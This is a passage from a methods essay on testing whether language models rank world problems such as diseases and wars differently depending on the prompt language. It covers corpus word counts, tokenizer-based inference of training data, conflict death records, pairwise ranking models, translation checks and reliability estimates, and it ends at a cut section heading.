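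Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) show how to measure word frequency in several languages in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They were testing how well 13 models judge whether a user's request is safe, and wanted to estimate how familiar each request's vocabulary was. They took random samples of 10 billion tokens each in English, French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, public collections of filtered web text in English and in other languages. They used special software to split the Japanese text, which has no spaces between words, and the Korean text into words. They then dropped the 200 most common words in each language and scored each request by the frequency of its rarest remaining word.

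When a request contained rare words, the models changed their verdicts more often after reading an explanation of a difficult term. Alloula and colleagues take this as a sign that models hold weaker prior beliefs about rarer things. The result concerns safety verdicts rather than importance, but the counting method would work well for an issue ranking. Equal samples make the counts comparable across languages, and a disease mentioned once in a million tokens would appear about 10,000 times in each sample, which is enough to estimate its share of coverage.

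FineWeb is only a proxy for the models' training text, because the developers of most of the 13 models haven't said what text they used. Counting words also doesn't detect new meanings. One request contained "learn Chinese", which sports fans use as an insult to players who are doing badly, implying they will end up playing in China. The words are common, and none of the models changed its verdict when given the explanation. For world problems, a similar error could arise with a word like "depression", which can mean an illness, an economic slump or an area of low air pressure.

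### Conflict phrases and recorded deaths

The closest thing to a published table of coverage and magnitude is in the supplement to *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 27 models whether satellite images showed damaged buildings. When the question named a place where a disaster had happened, false reports of damage rose from 7.4% to 12.6% of the images of intact buildings. The researchers attribute this to what the models learned from text. In two OLMo-2 models, knowledge of a disaster rose with the number of times the training text mentioned it (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.59).

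For a related test, Chen and colleagues compiled figures on 34 countries. They took the number of deaths in organised violence from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project. For each country, they also counted seven phrases in Dolma 1.7, a corpus made for training OLMo models. Each phrase combined the country's name with a term for fighting, such as "Iraq war", "Iraq civil war" or "airstrikes in Iraq". The table below gives their counts for the nine countries they classed as affected by conflict. The percentages are calculated from those counts, treating the nine countries as the full list of problems.

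| Country | Deaths, 1989–2024 | Share of deaths | Conflict phrases | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 413,311 | 39.2% | 389,904 | 10.0% |
| Ukraine | 245,068 | 23.2% | 1,218,636 | 31.3% |
| Iraq | 127,241 | 12.1% | 1,984,053 | 51.0% |
| Nigeria | 73,822 | 7.0% | 10,826 | 0.3% |
| Somalia | 64,575 | 6.1% | 21,210 | 0.5% |
| Yemen | 62,779 | 6.0% | 187,515 | 4.8% |
| Turkey | 32,084 | 3.0% | 8,088 | 0.2% |
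| Philippines | 21,513 | 2.0% | 9,161 | 0.2% |
| Libya | 14,003 | 1.3% | 61,003 | 1.6% |

Coverage follows deaths loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the nine countries. Iraq has 1.7 times as many recorded deaths as Nigeria but 183 times as many phrases.

Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of phrases. "Iraq war" is the usual English name for a particular war, so the search finds it easily. Most people write "Syrian civil war", which doesn't match "Syria civil war", and an article about the armed group Boko Haram can describe the fighting in Nigeria at length without using any of the seven phrases. Germany, which is outside the nine, has 25,963 phrases and 23 deaths, presumably because many pages discuss the world wars and the death count starts in 1989. These mismatches matter little for Chen and colleagues, who wanted a rough indicator of how prominent conflict is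 in text about each country. They would matter much more for an issue ranking, where the names would have to include adjectives and the names of armed groups, and the text and the deaths would have to cover the same period.

The study also suggests how such associations affect a model's answers. When open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) were given an image showing no damage from a country without major recent conflict, they reported damage 19.3% of the time if they guessed it came from a conflict-affected country and 6.9% of the time otherwise. Of these wrong guesses about the country, 58% named Ukraine. Iraq has more phrases than Ukraine, so the amount of text can't fully explain the guesses, and the landscape's appearance must also matter.

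Dolma also can't be used to compare languages this way. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes it as an English corpus of three trillion tokens, so the coverage shares in the table are for English only. A researcher would need the same counts in another language, such as Arabic, to predict how a ranking of these wars should change with the prompt language.

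### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The developers of the most widely used models don't publish their training text. Researchers have found three indirect ways to learn about it, but they designed all three to recover something broader than the coverage of one problem.

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often release it even when they keep the model closed, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, which for English are mostly single letters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token, then repeats this tens of thousands of times. The released tokenizer lists the merges in order, which shows which pair was most frequent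 at each step.

This order limits what the mixture of languages can have been. Suppose the text was English and Spanish, with English making up an unknown fraction α. In sample text, the pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times per thousand in English and 2 in Spanish, while "q" and "u" occurs 5 times in English and 12 in Spanish. (These numbers are invented.) If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then

30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 12(1 − α)

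which means that α is at least 29%. Suppose that "d" and "e" (10 in English, 25 in Spanish) also came before "i" and "n" (20 and 10). The same calculation then shows that α is at most 60%. A real tokenizer supplies a huge number of these inequalities. Because the sample text never matches the original exactly, some of them will conflict, and the method looks for the proportions that violate them least.

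Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With 112 languages, the typical error for each language's share was about 0.01 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. The typical error was 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of source (such as books and web pages) that share most of their vocabulary. The method also depends on sample text that resembles the tokenizer's training data. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

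The method estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, including 2.8% that was Spanish, compared with 3.2% non-English text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer. The text used to train a tokenizer may differ from the text used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's own training data.

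This method can't recover the coverage share of Chagas. A researcher could try making "Spanish text about Chagas" a category of its own, but that text uses almost the same letter pairs as other Spanish text, and there is far too little of it to change the order of the merges.

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), estimates how often individual tokens appear in a tokenizer's training text. A token's number reflects how early the tokenizer's training created it, and early tokens tend to be frequent. Zhang and colleagues found that the relationship between number and frequency looks much the same in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, and in web pages, code and mathematics, so they could measure it on text they had and apply it to a tokenizer whose training text they didn't have. Tokens with similar numbers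 still vary in frequency, so the method fits several trend lines and weights them by how many known tokens lie near each one.

In controlled tests, the average error was as low as 3% of a token's true frequency. It was 5.7% to 5.8% for the tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model whose public training text allowed a check under realistic conditions. The method works only for tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding.

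This could give a usable number for a few problems. If "dementia" and "demencia" each have their own token, a researcher could estimate how common each word is. But "malaria" has the same spelling in English, Spanish and Italian, so its estimate would mix the three languages. A rarer name like "Chagas" is probably split into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Calculating a coverage share requires counts for every problem on the list, so even one missing name makes the share unusable.

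The third approach is to let the model write freely. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 open base models, many of which had incomplete documentation. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, collected 5,000 to 10,000 of its texts, and had another language model sort these into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. On 300 documents from real training sets, the sorting agreed well with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.746, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The share of web-like text that models produced correlated at 0.916 with the share of web text in their training data. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less well.

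In principle, a researcher can use this method to measure the coverage of a single problem by counting the texts about it in the output, but rare topics require many samples. If one free text in 20,000 concerned Chagas, a set of 10,000 would probably contain one or none. A standard error of 10% of the estimate requires about 100 such texts, and so about two million samples, or more if only a small fraction of them are in Spanish. The method also requires a base model, because instruction tuning changes what a model writes about, and companies that sell access to a chat model rarely let users start from an empty prompt. Nobody appears to have checked the method against known counts for individual topics.

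Even after all this, the test would be circular, because the measure of coverage and the ranking would both come from the same model. If the model often writes about Chagas in Spanish and also ranks it high in Spanish, both could result from the amount of Spanish text on the disease, or from the model associating Spanish with Latin America. Counts from a corpus avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's output. For closed models, the best option is usually to count in a public corpus such as FineWeb-2 and assume that the developer's web text resembles it.

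### News archives and Wikipedia

News archives are a poor substitute for training text when comparing languages, though some researchers use them, or Wikipedia, because they are easier to search. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) used GDELT, a database of news events, to measure the gap in news coverage between conflict zones. According to the paper, GDELT leans heavily towards English and misses much local-language reporting on conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A problem's share of Swahili coverage in such an archive might therefore depend on a handful of outlets. News also favours sudden events, so an earthquake may get more articles in a week than dementia gets in a year, whereas the web text that models learn from also includes medical advice, forums and old textbooks.

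A large advantage of Wikipedia is that it links articles on the same subject across languages. A researcher who finds the English article on Chagas disease can go straight to the Spanish one without making a list of names, then compare the articles' lengths or count mentions of the disease throughout each edition.

Page views are also easy to get, but they measure what people read, not what they write. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between Wikipedia page views and mentions in OLMo's training text across their 2,000 items. The correlation was only 0.41 among the most mentioned items and 0.10 among the least mentioned. The 0.41 figure is the relevant one for a list of major world problems, and it is too low for page views to replace a count of mentions.

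The size of a Wikipedia edition, like a language's share of a corpus, doesn't show which problems get the attention. But the amount of text in a language does seem to affect how strongly a model's associations come through in that language. Chen and colleagues repeated their satellite test in ten languages, using a version that gave the date of the disaster as well as the place, and averaged the results over ten open-weight models. False reports of damage rose by 10.6 percentage points in languages with more than a million articles (English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic) and by 2.1 points in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, which have between 16,000 and 127,000. The models may also just follow questions less well in the smaller languages. In the smallest editions, even the coverage shares may reflect the interests of a few volunteers.

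Starting from English can also bias the list of problems. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) compares articles about wars in 20 editions of Wikipedia. It began with 788 wars since 1900 from a category in the English edition. The researchers kept 158, after removing wars whose opposing sides shared an official language and those where they couldn't settle which languages belonged to which side. They then followed links from those articles in every edition to find more battles and conflicts, which partly makes up for starting from English. The shared-language rule suits a study of how each side describes its enemy, but it probably excludes most civil wars, including many of the deadliest. For a ranking of problems, it would be better to collect candidates from several languages and merge the lists.

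No published count seems to compare the same set of diseases or wars in two or more languages, so there are no real figures to replace the invented ones for English and Spanish. This is surprising, since FineWeb-2 makes the count fairly easy. A useful first study would count 30 or so problems in several languages of FineWeb-2 and in the matching Wikipedia editions, and report how well the coverage shares agree.

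### Disease burden and conflict deaths

Deaths are the simplest measure of a disease's size. Health researchers often prefer disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with illness, weighted by its severity. For example, a child who dies of malaria at the age of two might lose 85 years. Someone who dies of dementia at 85 after six years of illness might lose seven years to early death, plus 2.4 for the illness at a weight of 0.4. The child's case then counts for about nine times as much as the older person's, while a count of deaths weighs them equally. A researcher should choose the measure before seeing any rankings, or report both.

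Estimates exist for individual countries as well as the world, but their quality varies. Where the authorities register nearly all deaths, the figures come mostly from death certificates. Elsewhere they depend on surveys, interviews with relatives and statistical models that use data from similar countries. Even world totals can be uncertain. The two estimates for Chagas, for example, differ by about a quarter in the number of infections.

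For wars, UCDP counts deaths from fighting that involves a government, fighting between other organised groups, and deliberate attacks on civilians. It draws on news reports and information from international bodies, charities and research centres, and uses the lower figure when in doubt. It does not count people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. It assigns deaths to the place where they happen, which can make them hard to match with text. Chen and colleagues note that UCDP records deaths in Gaza and the West Bank under Israel, so a search for "war in Israel" would miss most of the writing about them.

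In *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2024), Vesco, Randahl and colleagues asked the people who compile UCDP's data how many deaths they thought had really occurred when the records showed a given number. Their answers imply that an event recorded with one death involved about two on average, and an event recorded with 100 involved about 130. For totals above 23,000, they thought the records were slightly too high. These estimates are the compilers' beliefs and were not checked against known death tolls, but few people know the sources better.

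That exercise covers only recorded events. Vesco and colleagues also review studies of events that went unrecorded. One, by Weidmann, found that international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008. Estimates of excess deaths in a single war can also differ widely, from about 25,000 to 329,000 for the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in the 1990s.

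### When the death count depends on coverage

Recorded conflict deaths depend partly on coverage, because some of the records come from news reports. ACLED, the other main database of political violence, has the same weakness. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* points out that ACLED under-records events in countries where the media have less access, so the real gap between violence and attention is probably wider than the measured one.

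Suppose that wars A and B each kill 10,000 people. Journalists can move freely in A but not in B, and records show 9,000 deaths in A and 4,000 in B. There are 90,000 articles about A and 8,000 about B. A gets 10 articles per recorded death and B gets 2, a fivefold gap. Per actual death, the gap is more than elevenfold. If a model then ranks A above B, an analysis that adjusts for recorded deaths will attribute part of the difference to A's higher recorded toll, although the actual tolls were equal, and will therefore underestimate the influence of coverage.

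Besides hiding an effect of coverage, bad data on magnitude can make one appear where there is none. Suppose that war C kills 20,000 people and war D kills 10,000, but poor records list 12,000 deaths for each. C gets more articles because it is the bigger war. A model that has learned the true tolls from good sources and judges by harm ranks C first. An analyst who sees equal tolls and unequal coverage will wrongly conclude that coverage explains the ranking.

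Disease figures can also be affected by media coverage. If Spanish-language media ran a long campaign about Chagas disease, more people would probably get tested and recorded cases would rise, even if the number of people infected stayed the same. Estimates that correct for missed diagnoses reduce this problem, and surveys that test a random sample of people avoid it.

An error in a disease's worldwide toll cannot explain why a model ranks the disease differently in Spanish and English, because the toll is the same whichever language the prompt is in. It can still mislead an analysis of the rankings within one language. Errors in national figures matter more for comparisons between languages, because researchers use those figures to judge whether a disease's high rank in Spanish fits Spanish-speaking countries. If coverage in Spanish has pushed up the recorded toll in those countries, an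 effect of coverage will look like a sensible answer for the region.

For conflicts, Vesco and colleagues provide software that generates plausible death tolls for any UCDP record. A researcher can draw 1,000 sets of tolls, repeat the analysis with each, and report how often the conclusion holds. This addresses uncertainty about the events UCDP recorded. For events that no one reported, the researcher needs sources that don't depend on the news, such as household surveys or lists of victims compiled after a war. These exist for only some conflicts.

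## Getting rankings that can be compared across languages

Besides coverage and magnitude, the comparison needs the model's ranking of issues in each prompt language. A difference between two rankings means little until the experimenter has ruled out the question format, the translation and chance as its cause.

An experimenter can ask the model an open question, or have it score each problem from 0 to 100, rank a full fixed list, or choose repeatedly between two problems.

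### Open questions

Only an open question, such as "What are the world's most important problems?", shows which problems a model mentions unprompted. This makes it a good way to test the effect of coverage, because coverage should affect what the model recalls. But someone then has to turn the model's answer, several paragraphs of prose, into a ranking.

In an informal test in May 2026, ten configurations of seven models were asked where they would give money if they had some. The aim was to see how closely their answers followed effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. A coder scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how openly it used the movement's ideas and noted the order in which the causes appeared. Global health came first for eight of the ten configurations.

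Some of the coding required judgment. Where an answer listed causes without ranking them, the coder took the order of mention as the ranking, although a writer may put the most important cause last. An answer naming two health charities and an animal charity counted as two causes, with health first. Missing causes are harder to handle. The answers named between two and five causes, and only three of the ten mentioned animal welfare. The model may have left it out of the other seven because it gave animals low priority, or may just have stopped writing. This could distort a comparison between languages, because a model that writes less in Swahili will leave out more problems. Answers can also be too long. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, found that models often wrote long sentences where a word or two was wanted, especially in languages in which they follow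 instructions less well.

Asking where to give money can produce a different ranking from asking what is important, because a huge problem may already have plenty of funding. One person who asked the giving question in French and Spanish saw little difference from English, but the answers varied a lot between attempts, so a few tries could easily have missed a modest effect.

Another person pointed out that a private chat window may still pass the user's saved instructions to the model. A saved hint about where the user lives would be especially damaging to a test of prompt language. Sending questions through the model's API, with no user profile attached, keeps saved instructions out. Two people should also code the answers independently, ideally from translations that hide the prompt language.

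### Scores and full rankings

Models use only a few of the numbers when they score problems from 0 to 100, although such scores are easy to collect and seem to show how far apart two problems are. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models score political texts that people had already compared in pairs, such as campaign advertisements compared by how negative they were. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. If a model gives 85 to dementia, malaria and six other problems, the experimenter can't rank those eight.

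One remedy for tied scores is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely score. Suppose a model's most likely score is 7 for both malaria and Chagas disease. For malaria, it assigns a probability of 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, for an average of 7.7. For Chagas disease, it assigns 30% to 6, 60% to 7 and 10% to 8, for an average of 6.8.

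Licht and colleagues found that having a model choose between pairs of texts measured the texts better than asking it for plain scores. But averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, did as well as pairs or better, at lower cost, when the prompt included a few examples. They tested only English texts about American politics. Many closed models also provide few probabilities or none, and a model that reasons before answering may put nearly all the probability on one score by the time it answers.

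Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave lower grades to texts in languages with little training data. If a model is similarly harsh or generous about everything in Swahili, the level of its scores doesn't reflect its priorities. Subtracting each language's average from its scores removes that difference.

A full ranking avoids ties and takes only one request. It does not show how far the first problem is ahead of the second, and with a long list the model may skip a problem or name one twice. The order in which the prompt lists the problems can also affect the result. In 15,000 rankings of five answers, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that an answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the prompt, instead of being 20% everywhere.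 This bias is small but could be larger for a list of 30 problems. Shuffling the list for every request keeps the order from favouring any one problem.

### Choices between pairs

Choosing between two problems is simpler than ordering thirty, and with enough repetitions the choices also show how strong each preference is. However, comparing pairs takes many more requests. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) needed 10,296 pairs to compare 144 scenarios. A list of 30 problems has 435 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders and four wordings, five times each, takes 17,400 requests per language.

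*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models among 500 outcomes, and reduced the number of requests by choosing each new pair for how informative it was likely to be. An experimenter comparing languages should use the same pairs in every language, because using different pairs could itself make the rankings differ.

The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into importance scores. It gives each problem i a score θᵢ and assumes that

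P(model picks i over j) = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The larger the gap between two problems' scores, the more often the higher-scoring problem wins. The gap equals the natural logarithm of that problem's odds of winning, which are its wins divided by its losses.

In an invented example, a model prompted in English picks dementia over malaria 60 times out of 100 (odds of 1.5) and malaria over Chagas 80 times out of 100 (odds of 4). The gaps in score are ln 1.5 = 0.41 and ln 4 = 1.39. The formula predicts odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 for dementia over Chagas, or about 86 wins in 100. In Spanish, the model picks dementia over Chagas two times out of three (odds of 2) and Chagas over malaria 60 times out of 100 (odds of 1.5). Real choices never fit the formula exactly, so software looks for the scores that make all the choices together most probable.

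| | Score in English | Score in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Malaria | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| Chagas | −1.06 | −0.10 |

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains that the choices determine only the differences between scores. Each column therefore has to be centred so that it adds up to zero. As a result, the scores can't show that a model takes all three diseases more seriously in Spanish. When the score for Chagas rises, the scores for the other problems must also fall by the same total, even if nothing about those problems has changed.

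The spread of the scores can also differ between languages. If the model chooses more randomly in Swahili, picking malaria over Chagas 60 times out of 100 instead of 80, the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.41 although the order is the same. An experimenter could mistake this for Chagas becoming more important. Dividing the scores in each language by their standard deviation or comparing ranks reduces the problem.

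Ties also need a rule, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) counts a tie as one win for each side. A problem that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so software usually pulls extreme scores slightly towards zero.

A single set of scores may also be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on four tasks, two factual (such as which city is larger) and two subjective (such as which joke is funnier). If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, any single ranking with random noise requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task. Sometimes their preferences were circular. For example,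 when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's choices better by assuming that it switches between several internally consistent rankings. For world problems, one ranking might follow death tolls and another might favour neglected diseases. Changing the prompt language could then change how often the model uses each ranking without changing the rankings themselves.

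*Utility Engineering* reports a more reassuring result, with outright circles in less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models. The two results are compatible, because a model can break the 80% rule without its preferences forming a circle. It is still worth reporting how often circles occur in each language and checking that the raw win rates support any large change in the scores.

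Pairwise comparisons seem to be the best main format for comparing languages, with a full ranking as a quick check. Open questions measure something slightly different. In *Utility Engineering*, even the largest models named their highest-scoring option only a little over 60% of the time when answering open questions.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items:

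τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

If the English ranking is dementia, malaria, Chagas and the Spanish ranking is dementia, Chagas, malaria, there are three pairs to compare. The two pairs that include dementia are in the same order in both languages, and the pair of malaria and Chagas is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. A single swap lowers τ this much because the list is so short. In a list of 30 problems, swapping two neighbours lowers τ only from 1 to 0.995.

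The value of τ does not show which problems moved. Suppose the English order is dementia, malaria, tuberculosis, dengue, Chagas. If Chagas jumps to second place in Spanish, it passes three diseases, and τ = (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. The order malaria, dementia, dengue, Chagas, tuberculosis also gives 0.4, although no disease has moved more than two places. The coverage explanation predicts which problems should rise, so a study has to report the change for each problem along with τ. Plain scores with many ties need τ-b, a version of the formula that allows for ties.

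### Translating the question

Two translators should each translate the same English question without seeing the other's version. Someone who has not seen the original then translates each version back into English. Native speakers then read each version by itself and explain what it means. The Spanish speakers should come from more than one country, because everyday names for a disease can vary. The names of the problems need the same translation and checks as the question, and every version must include the same scope statement.

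Back-translation raises many false alarms. In *Clash of Languages*, the study of political topics in sixteen languages, one model translated 1,770 short phrases and two other systems translated them back. Only 46% of the phrases came back word for word from one system and 63% from the other, but many mismatches were harmless synonyms. A Spanish phrase for "supporting", for example, came back as "in favor of". A separate model gave 89% of the translations its top mark for equivalence. Swahili had the most phrases that failed both kinds of check.

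Back-translation can also miss an error, and words like "important", "serious" and "urgent" are especially risky. Rabies is about as serious as a disease can be for the person who has it, but it kills far fewer people than dementia. A cholera outbreak is more urgent than dementia but not necessarily more important. A Spanish translator might reasonably write "el problema más grave", which is closer to "the most serious problem", and a back-translator might turn that into "the most important problem" because the phrase is common in English.

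The experimenter can check for this by asking the question with all three words in both languages. If the Spanish ranking for "important" is closer to the English ranking for "serious" than to the English ranking for "important", the translators probably swapped the two ideas.

With only one translation per language, every change of language is also a change of wording, and no analysis can separate the two effects. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas in Korean and in a single English translation. Across eight models, the preferred option changed between the languages on two to six dilemmas, but it might have changed on just as many between two English translations.

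A second, independent translation shows how much wording matters within a language. Suppose rankings correlate at 0.85 between two Spanish versions and between two English versions, but at only 0.60 between any Spanish version and any English one. The extra disagreement then comes from the language. If the two Spanish versions also correlated at only 0.60, rewording the Spanish question would change the ranking as much as switching to English, and there would be no sign of a separate language effect. Two versions give only a rough estimate of the effect of wording, so more are better. Extra translations can't remove a difference that every good translation shares, such as the everyday sense of "demencia" as madness.

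Wording can have a large effect. *Clash of Languages* had only one translation per language, but each prompt used one of five near-synonyms, such as "about" or "regarding". After a correction for noise, changing the synonym moved the models' position by 0.163 on the study's scale, more than half the 0.284 shift from changing the language.

### Order, refusals and settings

Won and colleagues show that the usual way to deal with a model that favours the first option, asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results, can hide the problem. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order. The average is 50%, which looks like neutrality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stuck to one letter in this way on all 18 dilemmas when its settings left little room for reasoning, but on only four with reasoning enabled.

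When a model gives the same letter in both orders of a pair, its answers pull the two problems towards equal scores in a Bradley–Terry analysis. If it does this more often in Swahili than in English, its Swahili ranking will look less decided even if its preferences are equally strong. The experimenter should count, for each language, the pairs on which the model mostly gives the same letter in both orders. Some will occur by chance, and Won and colleagues put the figure for a truly indifferent model at about a third of their items. Chawla and colleagues replaced A and B with random labels, which discourages a preference for a letter but not for whichever option comes first.

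Models also sometimes refuse to choose. Opus refused 74 of 720 Korean requests sent through the API, and none sent through Anthropic's command-line tool. A program that searches each answer for an "A" or a "B" can mistake a refusal for a choice, as happened in an early version of the analysis by Won and colleagues. *Clash of Languages* searched for typical refusal phrases in every language and checked each match by hand. Counting refusals as ties would move the two problems closer together in the ranking, so it is better to leave refusals out, report their number by language, and repeat the analysis without any pair that the model often refuses in one of the languages.

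Every question should be repeated, because a single answer may be a fluke. If the true rate is 50%, the rate measured from 40 answers will typically be within about 8 percentage points of it. But repeating the same wording does not show whether a different wording would change the answer. In *Clash of Languages*, wording accounted for most of the variation, and setting the models to pick the most likely next token each time barely reduced it. After a few repeats, extra requests are therefore more useful for testing new paraphrases.

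Web search should be off, because a Spanish question may otherwise bring up Spanish news from that week, and the ranking would then reflect those pages as well as the training text. The model may also give pages different weight depending on their language. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* tested models on conflicting statements in five languages, and three of four models favored the Russian statements least often when results from all prompt languages were combined.

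The experimenter should record whether the model reasoned at all, as well as the language it reasoned in. With the same settings, Opus reasoned on 562 of 720 English requests but only 150 of 717 Korean ones, although the Korean prompts were longer. A difference between its English and Korean rankings could therefore come from how often it reasoned before answering.

### How much agreement to expect

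Even if a model had the same priorities in two languages, its measured rankings would differ because each contains noise. Researchers can estimate this noise by randomly splitting the English paraphrases into two halves, making a ranking from each half, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. The halves should contain different paraphrases, because repeating the same wording in both would make the rankings agree too closely.

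When scores are compared by ordinary correlation, the highest correlation to expect between two languages is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A language's reliability is the correlation between two repeated sets of scores in that language. If it is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then be close to this limit, even though it seems to show a substantial difference between the languages.

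Each half uses only half the answers, so its scores are noisier than the full set's. A standard correction estimates the reliability of the full set as 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. In *Clash of Languages*, r was 0.87 for scores averaged over all eleven models, which gives 0.93. For one model on one topic in one language, the reliability was only about 0.4. Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other ten, but the researchers estimate that this correlation would be 0.91 without sampling noise.

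The square-root rule does not hold exactly for Kendall's τ, so the simplest approach is to compare one English half-set with another English half-set and then with a Spanish one. If the average τ is 0.75 within each language and 0.73 between them, coverage and location can explain little of the disagreement between the languages.

### Survey questions in eight languages

*Polyglots or Multitudes?*, by Labat and colleagues, is a useful model for such checks. Its questions come from the European Values Study, a survey of beliefs. The researchers matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and used the 24 with five-point answer scales. These cover work, family, immigration, the environment and concern for other people, but none involves ranking problems.

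They first gave ten of the questions to all their models. For each question, they found the share of the 5,760 prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. They kept models whose average share was above 40%, twice the figure for random guessing. Only seven passed, all instruction-tuned, and these then answered the other 14 questions. Some of the inconsistency was only in how strongly a model agreed or disagreed. When "agree" and "agree strongly" counted as the same answer, and likewise for the two kinds of disagreement, the most consistent model's average share over all 24 questions rose from 59% to 77%.

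The screen pools all eight languages, which is a flaw for anyone studying language effects. If a model always gave the same answer within each language, but its eight languages were split evenly among four answers, it would score 25% and fail, even though it would be a perfect "multitude". A study of issue rankings should instead screen for consistency within each language.

Base models did badly. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B averaged 28% on the first ten questions, against 63% for the tuned version. Knowing the order of the options reduced the uncertainty about the base model's answer by 0.93 bits, out of a possible 2.32, while knowing the language reduced it by only 0.015. The base model was largely answering by position, so the lack of a language effect is weak evidence about what it absorbed from its training text. It might be better to test a base model by comparing the probabilities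 it gives to two complete sentences, such as "Malaria is a bigger problem than Chagas" and the same sentence with the names exchanged.

Language affected the seven consistent models' answers much more on some questions than on others. With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, knowing the language could remove at most 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the answer. It removed 0.56 bits on whether people need a job to develop their talents, 0.43 on whether adult children have the main duty to care for a sick parent, and just under 0.4 on whether work should come before leisure and whether having children is a duty to society. It removed only 0.12 to 0.15 bits on whether men have more right to scarce jobs, whether same-sex couples are equally good parents, and whether the respondent would give up income to prevent pollution. An issue ranking could be just as uneven, with some problems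 keeping the same rank in every language and others moving a lot, so an average over the whole list could hide the effect of language.

Labat and colleagues did not test paraphrases and had only one translation per language, so some of these differences may come from wording. The questionnaires are also country-specific. The English version asks whether employers should put British people before immigrants, and how concerned the respondent is about elderly people in Great Britain. On questions like these, changing the language can also change the country being asked about. The four questions with the largest language effects do not name a country, but a model could still have inferred one from the language.

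## Separating local relevance from coverage

A model that guesses a user's country from the prompt language may be giving users what they want. Someone who asks "Which disease is most important?" may mean in their own country, and then the right answer depends on where they live. Chagas belongs near the top of the list in Bolivia and at the bottom in Kenya. But if they mean in the world as a whole, the right answer is the same whatever language they ask in.

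A difference between languages points to a fault only under the second meaning. Even then, neither ranking has to be wrong, since dementia and malaria can each reasonably come first. But nothing in the question gives a reason for the choice between them to depend on the language.

Without a scope statement, the question is easily read as asking about the speaker's own country. People often don't name their country because the listener usually knows where they live. Someone who asks when the tax year ends rarely adds "in this country". Opinion pollsters also tend to ask about the most important problems facing the nation, so a good deal of text about "the most important problems" is about a single country. If a prompt doesn't name a country, its language may be the only clue to which one is meant.

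### Language as a clue to place

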